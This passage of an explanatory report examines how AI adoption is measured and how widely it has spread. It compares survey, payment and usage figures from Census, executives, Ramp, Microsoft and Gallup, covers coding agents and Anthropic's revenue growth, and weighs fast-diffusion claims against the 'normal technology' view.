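Allen considers these differences in sampling and unit the biggest cause of the spread, but that looks doubtful for the widest gap, the 60 points between the Census figure of 18% and the executives' 78%. When Census researchers weighted their own survey by employment in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), they got 32%. Weighting therefore accounts for 14 of the 60 points, and most of the rest must have other causes. Allen suggests several. Businesses in the Census survey may still take the question to mean substantial use, and about one in ten answers "do not know". Executives may know more about their firms than whoever fills in a government form, but they are also under some pressure to look modern.

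*AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) describes two private measures that count different things. The consultancy McKinsey reports that nearly nine in ten respondents work at organizations that regularly use AI, but more than a third of those respondents are at organizations with revenue above $1 billion. Ramp tracks payments, and found that 55.9% of the American businesses in its sample paid for an AI product in September 2026, up from 46.6% in December 2025, a growth rate of about 27% a year. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) points out that payment data miss free tools and AI features inside other software.

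Microsoft puts American use at 33.0% in the second quarter of 2026, little more than half the 61.8% in Bick and colleagues' survey. The gap arises partly because they count different things as AI. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) notes that Microsoft covers only selected websites and apps and leaves out AI built into office software. A survey respondent may count such features, and may also say yes after trying a chatbot only once. Nobody knows whether Microsoft's method undercounts to the same degree everywhere. If it does, the true world share is about 35% and could grow by ten percent a year for only 11 years, not 17.5, before reaching 100%.

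Estimates of adoption range from 18% to nearly 90%, but the disagreement matters less for a growth forecast than it first appears, because all the recent growth rates are well above ten percent. A forecaster who uses one series, based on the same question throughout, will get the direction right and the speed roughly right. Checking a forecast from one series against another will lead to large errors.

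### How much people use it

Total use of AI is the number of users multiplied by how much each one uses it. If the share of American adults who use AI rose from 62% to 90% over a decade, the number of users would grow about 1.5-fold, ignoring population growth. For total use to grow 10% a year, or 2.6-fold over the decade, average use per user would also have to rise by about 6% a year.

The simplest measure of depth, how often users turn to AI at work, barely changed in the year to November 2025. Allen's figures from the worker survey show that daily use grew by 32%, to 12% of workers, while use of any kind grew by 31%, to 41%. About three in ten users were daily users in both years. Gallup found similar levels of use. Its February 2026 poll, reported in Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026), found that half of employees used AI at work, up from 21% in mid-2023, and that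 13% used it every day.

Frequency of use doesn't measure how much of the day people spend with AI. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) estimates that AI assisted between 1% and 7% of all American work hours in late 2024 and saved 1.4% of them. FRED Blog reported in August 2026 that both the hours assisted and the time saved had trended upward since then. But the 2024 range is too wide to tell how fast assisted hours have grown.

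AI use is spread across many occupations but is often limited within them and within firms. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) linked the worker survey to detailed lists of tasks. In 80% of occupations and 40% of job tasks, at least one worker in five used generative AI, but in most of those occupations and tasks fewer than half did. The Census researchers found that 57% of the firms using AI did so in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing.

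Growth is strongest in software, where AI agents now do work unattended. Microsoft counted 83,000 proposed code changes involving AI agents on GitHub in May 2025 and 2.3 million in March 2026, about 28 times as many. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*, reports that the number of customers paying by usage for Microsoft's Copilot assistant rose by more than 75% in one quarter. These products are young, and growth from a small base tends to be fast. But with agents, the length of the working day no longer limits depth of use.

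### What customers pay

Revenue reflects both the number of users and how much each one uses AI, since customers who use more generally pay more. It also changes when a company changes its prices or wins customers from rivals.

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times the $1.4 billion of a year earlier. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (Fortune, 2026) reports from a securities filing that revenue grew by about 47% over the previous quarter, after about 144% the quarter before. These rates imply revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second. Revenue therefore rose by about $6.8 billion in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third, so growth slowed in dollars as well as in percentage terms.

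Even the slower rate, 47% a quarter, multiplies revenue by 4.7 each year. Four years of that growth would take revenue from the current pace of $68 billion a year to about $32 trillion, roughly the size of the American economy, so the rate is bound to fall a long way. At ten percent a year, revenue would reach about $176 billion in a decade.

One company's revenue is also a bad proxy for overall AI use. The FRED Blog reports that the share of businesses paying OpenAI levelled off after 2025 while Anthropic's share climbed steeply, until Anthropic had the most paying businesses in Ramp's data. So some of Anthropic's growth came from gaining market share, which can't continue indefinitely.

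### Fast to spread, slow to absorb

Bick and colleagues found that generative AI had spread through American workplaces as fast as the personal computer did, counting from each technology's first mass-market product. When they counted use at home as well, it had spread faster than either the computer or the internet. Newer survey results show that more than half of American adults were using generative AI by the second quarter of 2025, two and a half years after ChatGPT's launch. In household records that Woo and Magee compiled, the internet took 12 years from its first commercial service to reach half of homes, and the computer took 25.

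Those comparisons make AI adoption look somewhat faster than it was relative to earlier technologies. The household records count from the earliest products, starting in 1975 for computers, and the equivalent start for generative AI would be a few years before ChatGPT. Households also had to buy a computer, whereas people can use a chatbot on devices they already own. Still, the share of adults using AI is rising by about 10 percentage points a year, as fast as home internet access rose around 2000.

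Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, draw nearly the opposite lesson from the same kind of data. They treat inventing better models, building products with them and spreading those products through the economy as separate stages. They argue that the last stage can go no faster than people and organizations change their habits, rules and ways of working, just as factories took decades to reorganize around electric motors. They object in particular to comparing AI's adoption with the computer's, because the comparison ignores the computer's price and the hours people spend using each technology.

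Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. Although 69% of firms used AI, nine in ten executives said it had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. More than two-thirds of the executives used AI regularly themselves, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week. That is less than 4% of a 40-hour week, so even a large productivity gain in those hours would barely change a firm's output. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by a total of 1.4% over the next three years.

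The executives' answers about the past may already be a little out of date. The three years they described began before most firms had AI tools worth reorganizing around, and the boom in coding agents had only just started when they answered. Software also shows that organizations can absorb AI quickly under the right conditions. Programmers already had a system for proposing, testing and reviewing changes that agents could use, and few other occupations have anything similar.

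The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Bick and colleagues count people who use AI at all, while Narayanan and Kapoor look at how much AI changes work. A worker who asks a chatbot to polish one email a week counts as a user, but their work has barely changed. The fast view is clearly right about the number of users, but the slow view of how much work changes fits most workplaces through early 2026, with programming as the big exception.

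There is some evidence that the pace of adoption varies with how organizations are run. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compared worker and firm surveys from the United States and Europe. Differences in workers and in the mix of firms explained an important part of the gaps in adoption between countries, but adoption was also closely linked to how firms managed their staff and whether they encouraged them to use AI. This is a correlation, and well-managed firms may have more work that suits AI. If encouragement does matter, some of the slowness is a choice that employers could reverse within months, without rebuilding anything.
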